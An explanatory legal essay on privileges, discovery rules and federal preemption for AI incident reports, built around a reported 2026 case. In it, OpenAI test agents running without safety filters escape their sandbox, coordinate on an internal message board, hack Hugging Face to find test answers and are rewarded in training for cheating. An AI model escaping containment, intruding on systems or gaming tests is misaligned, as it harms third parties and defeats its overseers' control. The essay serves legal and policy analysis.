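# Legal privileges and federal preemption for shared AI incident reports

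## Why can reporting an AI incident create legal risk?

An incident report is a written account of a safety failure or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not). Companies write them for regulators, reporting bodies, one another and the public, mostly so that others can fix the same weakness in time. In the United States, writing a report also exposes the company to legal risk. People the report blames may sue over its contents, people harmed by the incident may use it as evidence, and a regulator may punish the company for what it admitted. Congress has reduced parts of this risk in aviation, health care and cybersecurity. Largely because of one break-in, officials and researchers have been debating since the summer of 2026 how frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) should report their own incidents, and on what legal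 terms.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials. It attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous system of AI agents, said it did not know which model powered them, and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement.

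OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a public post on July 21 that the agents were its own, and labelled its findings preliminary. It had been running ExploitGym, a test in which models try to find and exploit software weaknesses. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through a flaw in third-party software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them.

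On August 26 the company followed up with a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them for it and had set its limits: they were to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). (Representative Greg Casar of Texas later gave the window as June 26 to July 13. On either account it left out May, when the agents first began leaving messages for one another.)

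Parts of OpenAI's technical report are frank about how the company handled early warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test, saw that agents were using an internal software server as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On July 5, a second alert led them to an administrator-level compromise of that server. OpenAI took it offline, applied fixes and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, but agents were on the public internet again the next day. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on July 20. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also estimated that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI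 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized these passages more bluntly, saying that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### The inquiries that followed

Officials began asking questions before the August report. Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the company on July 31 in fairly cooperative terms. Rep. Casar and 28 other House members wrote a sharper letter dated August 10, asking for the logs and for details of "any potential negligence on the part of OpenAI" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). According to Reuters and Verge headlines collected in PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026), Alabama opened a probe and its attorney general subpoenaed the company.

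After August 26, the questions drew on OpenAI's own statements. Casar (2026) told the company on September 2 that its written answers revealed "significant security errors", and he cited the June 27 and July 5 alerts against it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation with a letter dated September 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was responding to the findings of OpenAI's internal investigation, which makes this the clearest case of a report leading to an inquiry. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after the company had detected rogue behaviour, asked 16 questions with answers due by October 1, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details".

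OpenAI's decision to publish does not fully explain the letters it received. The July and early August letters were about a break-in that was already public, and the September ones came in a week when several AI researchers were publicly warning that the technology could kill everyone. Publishing also gave the company a report to cite when senators from both parties demanded information. Its spokesperson replied that OpenAI had "published a detailed report on what happened", as quoted in Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

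A company that reports an incident early also risks being accused later of understating it, because the first account is nearly always incomplete. Casar wrote that the August reports showed an incident "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested". Blumenthal (2026), a senator from Connecticut, likewise wrote of a campaign more sprawling "than previously disclosed". A company can avoid this accusation by waiting until it understands the whole incident, but that leaves everyone else exposed in the meantime.

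On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. LASST is not seeking damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. The complaint rests on California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws and quotes OpenAI's own account of the test. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

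### One document, two kinds of reader

Other developers have good reason to want a frank report like this one. OpenAI described how the behaviour arose, as well as the software flaw that let its agents out. If it had reported only the flaw, a competitor could have patched it but learned nothing else. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Models were more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked on a task. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded models for cheating and for probing their surroundings, which reinforced both habits. Another developer can use these findings to remove impossible tasks, check what its own training rewards, and treat messages between agents as a warning sign.

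A plaintiff can use the dates in the same document to argue that the company knew about a problem. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to the complaint quoted in Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Law360's headline, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, gives the same theory. The entry for June 27, when responders saw the message board and let the run continue, bears directly on that allegation. It may not prove the allegation, because OpenAI also wrote that the significance of the messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response.

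Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is just as valuable to "a plaintiff, regulator, or prosecutor". In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI probably could not have kept its involvement hidden, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. But outsiders could not easily have reconstructed who at OpenAI saw which alert and what they decided. Those details are what make a report useful to other developers, but a cautious lawyer would strike them out.

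Under California's AB 316, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A developer's description of what its AI agents did is therefore hard to separate in court from a description of what the developer did.

### Who receives a report, and who requires it

The legal risk depends partly on who receives the report. A company may report to a regulator, which can act on the information, or to a neutral body that collects and analyses reports but has no power to punish, as NASA does for aviation. It may tell competitors, who can fix the same weakness but can also exploit the company's embarrassment. It may also make the report public. OpenAI notified Hugging Face, JFrog (the maker of the flawed software), and authorities in the European Union, and it reported publicly as well, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy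 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

Reporting is mandatory when a law requires companies to report incidents that meet a set threshold, and voluntary when companies decide for themselves. California has a mandatory scheme for frontier developers, but GovAI notes that state officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below its threshold. The federal guidance of October 2026 on incidents in AI training and testing is voluntary. The American public therefore knows much of what it does about the break-in because the companies involved chose to publish.

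A company that fears a lawsuit can stay silent if reporting is voluntary. If reporting is mandatory, the company must file something but still controls how much it explains, so fear of a lawsuit will tend to produce a thin report that satisfies the statute without helping others learn from the incident. Under either arrangement, legal risk most affects the reporting of near misses, because people outside the company may never learn of them. GovAI wants mandatory schemes to cover near misses partly for that reason.

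### Three separate exposures

CNA reported that President Trump's AI task force discussed in November 2026 how operators of critical infrastructure might report cyberattacks "without fear of legal consequences". The phrase covers at least three different fears, and a law that removes one may leave the others in place.

**A sharing claim** is a lawsuit over the act of reporting. The typical one is defamation, which is a false statement of fact, made at least carelessly to a third person, that damages somebody's reputation. If Hugging Face had guessed on July 16 and named the wrong developer, that developer might have had a defamation claim. OpenAI took a smaller risk of the same kind when it attributed previously unknown flaws to JFrog's product, though a dispute looks unlikely because JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce them. OpenAI called another affected company only "Organization 1".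 Other sharing claims include invasion of privacy, if a report exposes personal details, and negligent reporting, if a careless report leads a reader into a loss. The LASST suit and the inquiries described above all concern the break-in and how OpenAI handled it, so they are not sharing claims.

**An underlying claim** is a lawsuit over the harm that the incident caused. It often rests on negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. LASST's suit is also an underlying claim, though it relies on other California laws. The incident report is evidence in this kind of lawsuit. A plaintiff can quote a published report in the complaint, as LASST did, and can seek an unpublished one through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. Even if no jury sees the report, the plaintiff can use it to decide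 which logs to demand and which engineers to question.

**Punishment by a regulator** is the third risk. An agency or a state attorney general may treat the admissions in a report as grounds for a fine, an order or a prosecution. Reporting late can also count against the reporter. Hoefer describes how Anthropic, another frontier developer, told the Philadelphia police in October 2026 that one of its models had sent them a false tip in July. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Congressional inquiries only partly fit this category, because Hawley can demand documents and cause embarrassment but cannot fine anyone.

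### Five protections

American law offers five main ways to reduce these legal risks. People often call any of them a "safe harbor" (GovAI, for example, recommends piloting safe harbor arrangements for AI), but each has a different legal effect.

| Protection | How it works | Exposure it meets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality from public-records requests | An agency that holds the report may refuse to release it to people who request government records | Use as evidence in an underlying claim, by closing one route to the report | A plaintiff can still seek the report from the company in discovery |
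| Reporting privilege | The report stays out of discovery, out of evidence, or both | Use as evidence in an underlying claim | The plaintiff can prove the same facts from logs and witnesses |
| Immunity for sharing | Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the act of reporting | Sharing claims | The report may still serve as evidence of the harm |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law, by express words or because the two conflict | Sharing claims under state law, and underlying claims only if the statute reaches that far | Federal claims, and any state claims that the statute preserves |
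| Enforcement forbearance | A regulator promises not to punish those who report, or to punish them less | Punishment by that regulator | Private lawsuits and other regulators |

None of the five, by itself, ends liability for the harm. Preemption comes closest, because Congress could displace all state negligence claims over AI incidents. But that would change who pays for accidents whether or not anyone had filed a report, and federal law would still apply. Preemption limited to claims over the sharing of information does not affect the injured party's case.

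Suppose that a privilege, immunity for sharing, this narrow kind of preemption and a promise of forbearance had all covered OpenAI's August report. Confidentiality would have been pointless because OpenAI put the report on its website. JFrog could not have sued over the description of its software, and the regulator that promised forbearance would not have taken action. A judge might have kept the report from a jury, even though it was public. LASST could still have sued over the break-in, but it would have had to prove the June 27 alert through OpenAI's monitoring records and the people who were on call that day. That would have taken longer and cost more than quoting a published report, and it might have failed.

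## What happens to an incident report that no special law protects?

Without one of these protections, a court treats an incident report much like any other business document. A plaintiff with an underlying claim can usually obtain it and show it to the jury. The company's best chance of withholding it is to prove that the report was part of its lawyers' work, but most companies that have tried this after a data breach have lost. This section mainly describes federal rules. State courts, including the San Francisco court where LASST sued OpenAI, have their own rules, which are similar but differ in places.

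### From the company's files to the jury

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side in a lawsuit can demand any material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case". The material need not be admissible at trial. A company's report on an incident is clearly relevant to a lawsuit over that incident, and a finished report takes little effort to hand over. Judges also consider which side has better access to the information, and after an AI incident that is nearly always the developer. If other companies have received the report, the plaintiff can also subpoena it from them. The judge can order the plaintiff to keep the report confidential, so discovery does not always lead to publication.

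The plaintiff then has to get the report past the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. This is rarely difficult, because Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts a party's own statements when the opponent offers them against it. For a company, these include statements by anyone it authorised to speak on the subject and by employees on matters within their jobs. The treatise section *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a company truck driver who hits a car and apologises for drinking. Many courts would once have excluded the apology because the driver had no authority to speak for the company, but the federal rule lets it in. A chat message in which an engineer said that somebody should have stopped a test would be admissible in the same way, even if the final report left it out.

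A company cannot use this exemption to introduce its own statements, as Indiana University Maurer School of Law explains in its notes on the rule. In a federal version of the LASST case, the plaintiff could read out OpenAI's entry for June 27, but OpenAI could not use the exemption to add that its leaders had not understood what the messages meant. It would have to use Rule 106, which lets a party insist that the jury also see other parts of a document that in fairness belong with the quoted part.

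Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also gives companies some limited help. A plaintiff cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence or a product defect, because companies might otherwise put off repairs for fear that they would be taken as an admission of fault. The plaintiff can still use the repairs as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

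Rule 407 covers many kinds of measures, including design changes, new warnings and even firing an employee. But it generally does not cover post-accident reviews or studies, according to another treatise section, *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. The new monitoring that OpenAI installed after the break-in is a remedial measure, and OpenAI's reconstruction of the missed alerts is a review. Its estimate that the new monitoring would have caught the agents a day earlier has elements of both, so a judge would have to decide how to treat it.

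The advisory committee's notes to Rule 407 explain that the rule covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm. OpenAI's fixes of early July came before the break-in, so the rule would not cover them. The same limit makes the rule nearly useless for near misses. If a company reports a near miss, makes a partial fix and then has an accident, both the report and the fix came before the harm, so the plaintiff can use them to show that the company knew of the danger.

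### Having the lawyers run the investigation

Two legal doctrines might still keep a report out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents prepared in anticipation of litigation, but an opponent can sometimes overcome it if they badly need the facts in those documents and cannot get them elsewhere. Neither doctrine protects the underlying facts. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a company that withholds what it told its lawyer about an alert must still say, if asked, when it saw the alert.

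After a data breach, companies often have an outside law firm hire the forensic investigators because they hope the investigators' report will then count as legal work. Three rulings from 2020 and 2021 show how this can fail.

In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to produce a report on its data breach, even though the security firm Mandiant had prepared it under the direction of the bank's lawyers. Capital One had had an agreement with Mandiant since 2015. After confirming the breach in July 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and they signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services, except that Mandiant would take direction from the lawyers and send its report to them. The judge accepted that the bank had expected lawsuits, but he ordered it to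 produce the report because Mandiant would have written much the same one under the earlier contract. The report had also gone to Capital One's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the company's accountant, and the bank had classed its original payments to Mandiant as "business critical" rather than legal expenses. The judge treated both facts as further evidence that the bank needed the report for business reasons.

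In the second case, the defendant was the law firm Clark Hill. Hackers attacked it in 2017 and obtained confidential information about a client, Guo Wengui, which later became public. Clark Hill's outside lawyers hired the consultants Duff & Phelps to investigate. The firm argued that its usual security vendor had separately investigated for business purposes, while Duff & Phelps had worked only for the lawyers. Boasberg (2021), in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, found no evidence that the usual vendor had ever produced any findings. Clark Hill had also stated in written answers that everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. Duff & Phelps's report included pages of advice on improving security and had gone to the firm's leadership, its IT staff and the FBI. The judge concluded that the firm had wanted cybersecurity expertise more than legal advice,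 and ordered it to hand over the report.

Rutter's, a convenience store chain, received two security alerts on May 29, 2019, and hired a law firm the same day. The next day, the law firm hired the consulting firm Kroll. Rutter's paid Kroll directly, and Kroll delivered its report to Rutter's. The stated purpose of Kroll's contract was to find out whether a breach had happened. The judge in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (M.D. Pa. 2021) reasoned that a company that did not yet know whether it had been breached could not have believed that it would be sued. The executive who signed the contract had also testified that he was not thinking about lawsuits at the time.

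The most important part of the Rutter's order for incident reporting is probably a footnote. The same executive had declared that the report would have looked substantially different, and might not have been necessary, without the threat of litigation or the duty to notify affected people. The judge answered that only litigation counts toward work-product protection. On that reasoning, a report that a company writes because a statute requires it is not work product, however likely a lawsuit is.

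The Virginia and Washington judges asked whether the document existed "because of" expected litigation, while the Pennsylvania judge asked whether litigation was its primary purpose. Under either test, the fact that any sensible business would investigate a breach even if it expected no lawsuit weakens the company's claim to protection.

Companies sometimes succeed in withholding a report. In the Capital One litigation, the bank was able to withhold a second report, by the accounting firm PwC. Akin Gump's *Protecting Privilege* explains that Capital One hired PwC after more than 60 lawsuits had arrived, to give its legal department an expert opinion, and had no earlier agreement with PwC for the work. Target won in 2015 because it had actually run two investigations, and Experian won in 2017 partly because its incident-response team never received the full report. McGuireWoods' *Can Any Data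 Breach Investigation Report Deserve Protection?* counts these among only a few successes and discusses another loss in December 2023.

*Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), by Debevoise, the law firm from the Capital One case, recommends that companies sign a separate contract for the legal investigation, pay for it from the legal budget, limit who receives the report and leave remediation out of its scope. It also argues that the case law punishes good security practice, because a vendor who already knows a company's systems can respond faster to a breach, but hiring one in advance weakens the claim to protection.

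This advice is sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but leaving out remediation makes the report much less useful to engineers at other companies. Running two investigations does not solve this problem, because the report worth sharing would come from the ordinary business investigation, and a plaintiff can obtain that report.

A recent appeals court decision is more favourable to companies. After Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, was arrested in a federal corruption case, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy hired two law firms to investigate. A trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to give the results to shareholders who were suing it. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that order in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FirstEnergy Can Shield Internal Probes From Suing Investors*, 2025). The court accepted that legal advice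 necessarily contains facts and stressed the need for "predictable and certain" standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations*.

Lawyers are now considering what the ruling means for forensic reports, which federal trial courts had often ordered companies to produce (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The ruling may help less than they hope, because FirstEnergy's lawyers were investigating possible crimes after an arrest, and the obvious purpose was legal advice. When an AI agent escapes from a test environment, the first purpose of an investigation is to find out how the agent got out and prevent another escape.

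### Giving the report to an agency

In most federal courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged report to a regulator waives the attorney-client privilege against everyone, including private plaintiffs. The privilege exists so that clients will be frank with their lawyers, and courts reason that a client willing to show a communication to an outsider does not need secrecy to be frank. They also reason that a client should not be able to choose which opponents see it.

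The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from North Dakota to Arkansas, disagrees. In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate possible bribery and had given the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission under subpoena. Another company then sued Diversified and asked for the report. The court held that Diversified had waived its privilege only towards the Commission, which lawyers call selective waiver. The judges feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring independent lawyers for internal investigations.

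Nearly every other federal appeals court that has considered selective waiver has rejected it. The most relevant decision for AI developers is *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. It arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer for the creators' heirs had asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft of documents from his office, and gave them the documents under a subpoena he had invited. The prosecutors promised not to pass the documents to outsiders, with some exceptions. The court held that sharing the documents had still waived the privilege. It reasoned that selective waiver encourages people to talk to the government, which was never the purpose of the privilege. Congress could adopt selective waiver, and has done so for banks that share material with their supervisors.

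Companies outside the Eighth Circuit have kept hiring lawyers to investigate them, although that court's worry seems reasonable. The other courts' rule more likely affects whether companies then give the lawyers' findings to the government. A developer in California that wants to keep its privilege has good reason to give an agency a separate factual summary and hold back the lawyers' analysis.

Work-product protection is harder to lose. A company usually loses it only by sharing the document with an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Withers' *Sixth Circuit Restores Privilege Protections in In re FirstEnergy Corp Mandamus Decision* explains that FirstEnergy kept its protection after sharing documents with its auditor. Courts have often treated an investigating agency as an adversary. A neutral reporting body with no power to punish looks more like the auditor, so a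 company that sent its report there would have a better argument for keeping the protection, provided the report was work product in the first place.

An agency that holds a report may also have to release it. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from outside the government. For decades, many courts held that required submissions were confidential only if releasing them would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

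The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. The Court ruled six to three that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

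This makes it fairly easy to protect a report that a company has otherwise kept to itself and submitted on a promise of secrecy. Protection is less certain if the company has already sent the report to a dozen competitors, because it may struggle to show that it keeps such information private. The information must also be commercial. The D.C. Circuit held in 2023, in a case about suppliers of execution drugs, that information is not commercial merely because releasing it would have commercial consequences. A description of how a developer trains its models would probably qualify, but an embarrassing account of who ignored an alert might not. Even where the exemption applies, a plaintiff can seek the company's own copy in discovery.

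### A privilege for honest self-criticism

Some defendants have asked courts to protect candid safety reviews whether or not a lawyer was involved. The idea of a "self-critical analysis" privilege goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice suit over a patient's death. The plaintiff wanted the minutes of staff meetings that reviewed patients' treatment. A federal trial judge in Washington refused to order their release, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another's work if the criticism could be used in a malpractice case. Over the next two decades, some judges applied the same reasoning to other kinds of internal review.

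The Supreme Court gave lower courts a strong reason not to create new privileges in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), although the case had nothing to do with safety. A professor who had been denied tenure alleged discrimination, and the federal agency investigating her complaint subpoenaed the confidential assessments of her work. The university argued that reviewers would be less honest if others might read their assessments. The Court unanimously refused to create a privilege. Congress had not provided one in the discrimination statute, and the Court doubted that disclosure would make reviewers much less candid. Some might hold back, but others might support their criticisms with better examples.

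Two years later the Ninth Circuit decided *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises*, in which an injured crew member wanted the minutes of the ship's safety committee meetings from before his accident. The court held that even if a self-critical analysis privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews. Companies already have good reasons to hold these reviews, including the wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits, and would rarely stop because a plaintiff might read the minutes. In 2000 the same court noted that it had never recognised the privilege.

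Courts rarely grant the privilege, because a company has to show that companies would hold far fewer reviews without it, and most cannot. But the reasoning in *Dowling* is more convincing about whether companies hold reviews than about what they write down, and it is even less convincing about whether they share them. A developer has to find and fix its own security flaws regardless of the law, but it gains much less by explaining them to its competitors, so the risk of a lawsuit could more easily deter it from sharing.

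### The common-law defence against defamation

The common law gives companies more protection against defamation claims over the reports they share. Most states recognise a qualified privilege for people who pass on information in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in it. A company that warns other developers about a shared weakness would normally qualify, as would one that alerts an official who can act on the information. If the warning wrongly blames a supplier through an honest mistake, the supplier's defamation claim will usually fail, even if the company was careless. Some states give absolute protection to certain statements made to officials.

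A speaker who acts with malice loses the qualified privilege. In most states, malice includes knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was true, and in some it also includes acting mainly out of spite. A speaker can also lose the privilege by telling more people than necessary. An email to the security teams at five other developers is therefore much safer than a public post with the same mistake. If Hugging Face had named the wrong developer in its public disclosure, it could not have counted on this defence.

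Even a company with a good defence may have to pay for a long case. Malice depends on what the report's author knew and believed, and a plaintiff who plausibly alleges it can often reach discovery. The company would then have to hand over drafts of the report and internal messages about it, some of which might help the people suing over the incident itself.

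## How do statutory reporting privileges work, and what do they leave open?

Courts have mostly refused to create a privilege for safety reports, but Congress has created privileges by statute for hospitals, road authorities and companies that suffer cyberattacks. It has also barred the conclusions of federal accident investigators from damages suits. All of these laws protect particular documents, so a plaintiff can still try to prove the same facts with other evidence. Most of the litigation has been about which documents count as other evidence.

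### How a hospital's report becomes privileged

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 (the Patient Safety Act) contains the most detailed of these privileges. It grew partly out of *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 Institute of Medicine report on medical mistakes. The Institute had warned that a reporting system can hold hospitals accountable or help them learn, but that doing both at once is hard. Congress left accountability to the existing regulators and courts, and set up a voluntary system for learning alongside them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees this system under its rule *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008).

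To join, a hospital signs a contract with a patient safety organization, a public or private body that collects reports from several providers, looks for patterns and sends back advice. HHS lists these organizations but does not run them. To qualify, an organization must have patient safety as its main activity, employ licensed or certified medical professionals and hold contracts with more than one provider. It cannot be part of a health insurer, and it has no power to punish the hospitals that report to it.

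Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug. She enters the dose in the patient's chart, and later writes an account of the mistake for the hospital to send to its patient safety organization. Under section 299b-21 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, her account becomes "patient safety work product" if the hospital prepared it for the organization and reported it, and if it could lead to better care. The term also covers the organization's analyses, and anything that reveals the hospital's deliberations as it gathers and analyses material to report. HHS treats the account as protected even before the hospital sends it, from the time the hospital documents that the account was collected for reporting, because hospitals would otherwise have rushed to report everything.

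The privilege does not cover the patient's chart, billing records, other original records or anything that the hospital collects or keeps separately, even if the hospital sends a copy to the patient safety organization. Whether a document is privileged can therefore depend on why someone wrote it. HHS's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), a guidance document, gives the example of witness statements. If staff write down what they saw for the hospital's claims managers, the statements are not work product. If they write the same words only for the patient safety organization, the statements can be privileged, although the witnesses can still testify.

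Once material qualifies, section 299b-22 of the U.S. Code bars anyone from obtaining it through a subpoena, discovery or a public-records request, and bars courts and disciplinary bodies from admitting it as evidence. The section overrides any other federal, state or local law, so a state judge in a malpractice case must apply it too. If the hospital shares the material in a way the Act permits, the material stays privileged, even in the recipient's hands. Attorney-client privilege, by contrast, rarely survives voluntary disclosure to an agency.

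Anyone who knowingly or recklessly breaches the Act's confidentiality rules by disclosing work product that identifies a provider, a patient or the person who reported also faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each act. A hospital that wanted to publish a full account of its own mistake, as OpenAI did in August 2026, would have to get permission from every provider it identified or remove the identifying details. A hospital also cannot dismiss an employee or refuse them a promotion for reporting in good faith.

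Most of the exceptions relax only the duty of secrecy, so a hospital can show the material to researchers, accrediting bodies, the Food and Drug Administration or the police, but a malpractice plaintiff still cannot use it. In a criminal case, a judge can release it after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Employees who sue over retaliation can use it as far as their case requires. Patients who sue for damages have no comparable exception, and none of the exceptions depends on whether the report was false.

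### When a state requires the same record

By late 2014, 26 states and the District of Columbia had systems for reporting harm to patients, and some states also required hospitals to keep incident records. A hospital that writes one report to satisfy both the state and its patient safety organization needs to know whether the federal privilege covers that report.

In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court decided that Congress had not meant the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act to protect information that a state already required hospitals to record. A woman had died after complications during spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital. Her estate sued the surgeons and asked for an incident report that a nurse had entered in the hospital's patient safety system. Because a Kentucky regulation requires hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, the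 court told the trial judge to read the report in private and release the required information. In 2016, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the surgeons' argument that the Act overrides state record-keeping rules that would strip a report of its privilege.

The Kentucky Supreme Court softened the rule that same year in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*. A hospital can now withhold the contents of its federally protected patient safety system if it has met its state reporting duties with other documents. A judge reviews those contents only if the hospital has not met those duties.

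HHS also took the view in its 2016 guidance that a document is not work product if a hospital prepares it to satisfy an outside duty. The hospital cannot meet such a duty with work product either, because it must keep work product confidential. HealthExec reported that HHS was concerned about providers that kept legally required records in the protected system and then claimed the records had to stay confidential.

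HHS's guidance is stricter than the statute in one respect. Its examples of protected documents are ones that a hospital prepares "solely" for its patient safety organization, a word missing from the statutory definition. The stricter reading makes the privilege harder to abuse, but if a nurse writes one frank account for both the patient safety organization and another reader, the whole account may lose the privilege. The hospital therefore has to choose between duplicate paperwork and weaker protection.

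Florida's highest court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). According to the National Law Review, Jean Charles Jr. sued the hospital over a neurological injury to his sister Marie and asked for documents about adverse incidents there over the previous three years. The hospital withheld its "occurrence reports", which it had sent to its patient safety organization. Horty Springer's *Southern Baptist Hosp. of Fla., Inc. v. Charles* (2015) says staff wrote these reports about any event that departed from routine or could have led to an injury.

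Charles relied on Amendment 7, which Florida voters added to the state constitution in 2004. It gives patients access to a hospital's records of any act or neglect that "caused or could have caused" injury or death (Justia, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.*, 2017). The right therefore extends to near misses and to incidents involving other patients.

An appeals court sided with the hospital in 2015, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed. In a passage the National Law Review quotes, the court reasoned that Florida law required hospitals to create and keep these reports and that Amendment 7 gave patients a right to see them. It concluded that the reports counted as records kept separately from the federal system, even though the hospital had put them in that system. The court also held that the Patient Safety Act did not preempt Amendment 7.

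Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, objecting that a state could now override Congress's definition of work product by deeming a report separate from the federal system that actually held it. Holland & Knight (2017), a law firm, similarly criticized the Florida court for having "sidestepped the Supremacy Clause", the part of the Constitution that makes federal law prevail over state law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017.

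The hospital's argument had some merit, because the Patient Safety Act preserves state duties to keep or report information only if the information is not work product. A state duty therefore cannot by itself determine what is work product. But if a hospital has to keep incident reports under state law and keeps them only in its protected system, either it has broken state law or the reports also served the state's purpose. If a court protected the reports anyway, the hospital could use a voluntary federal programme to avoid a mandatory state requirement.

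It is harder to say how much information a state could remove from the privilege by requiring hospitals to report it. Maine already requires hospitals to submit root cause analyses of their most serious incidents, the kind of candid explanation the Patient Safety Act was meant to encourage. Maine keeps those analyses confidential, but another state might not. A federal privilege for AI incident reports would face the same problem wherever a state requires a report on the same incident, unless Congress specified which law prevails.

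### A fatal crash in Pierce County

The U.S. Supreme Court has not ruled on the scope of the Patient Safety Act's privilege, but it has interpreted a similar one for road safety data. Under the Hazard Elimination Program, the federal government paid states and counties to improve dangerous stretches of road. To qualify, a county had to survey its roads, identify the hazards and decide which to fix first.

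A county's list of unfixed road hazards is strong evidence for anyone injured at one of them. According to a history from the National Academies Press, states refused for this reason to comply with requirements to gather such information, and in 1986 many still did not track accidents on all of their highways. Congress created a privilege for the data in 1987. Some state courts then held that plaintiffs could obtain the data in discovery even if it was inadmissible at trial, so Congress extended the privilege to discovery in 1991. In 1995 Congress extended the privilege again, from data that an agency "compiled" for the programme to data that the agency "compiled or collected".

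On July 5, 1996, Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a car accident at the junction of 168th Street East and B Street East in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already applied unsuccessfully for federal money to improve the junction. It had applied again in April, and the approval arrived on July 26.

A lawyer for her husband, Ignacio Guillen, asked the county for the junction's accident history. The lawyer said he wanted only the accident records that might have gone into a report written specifically for a safety project there, not any such report. The county refused, arguing that the privilege covered those records too. Guillen sued under the state's public-records law, and later also sued for negligence. In the records case, the trial judge ordered the county to release police accident reports, a State Patrol list of accidents, two collision diagrams and a draft memo by the public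 works director. An appeals court held that the privilege protected only the memo.

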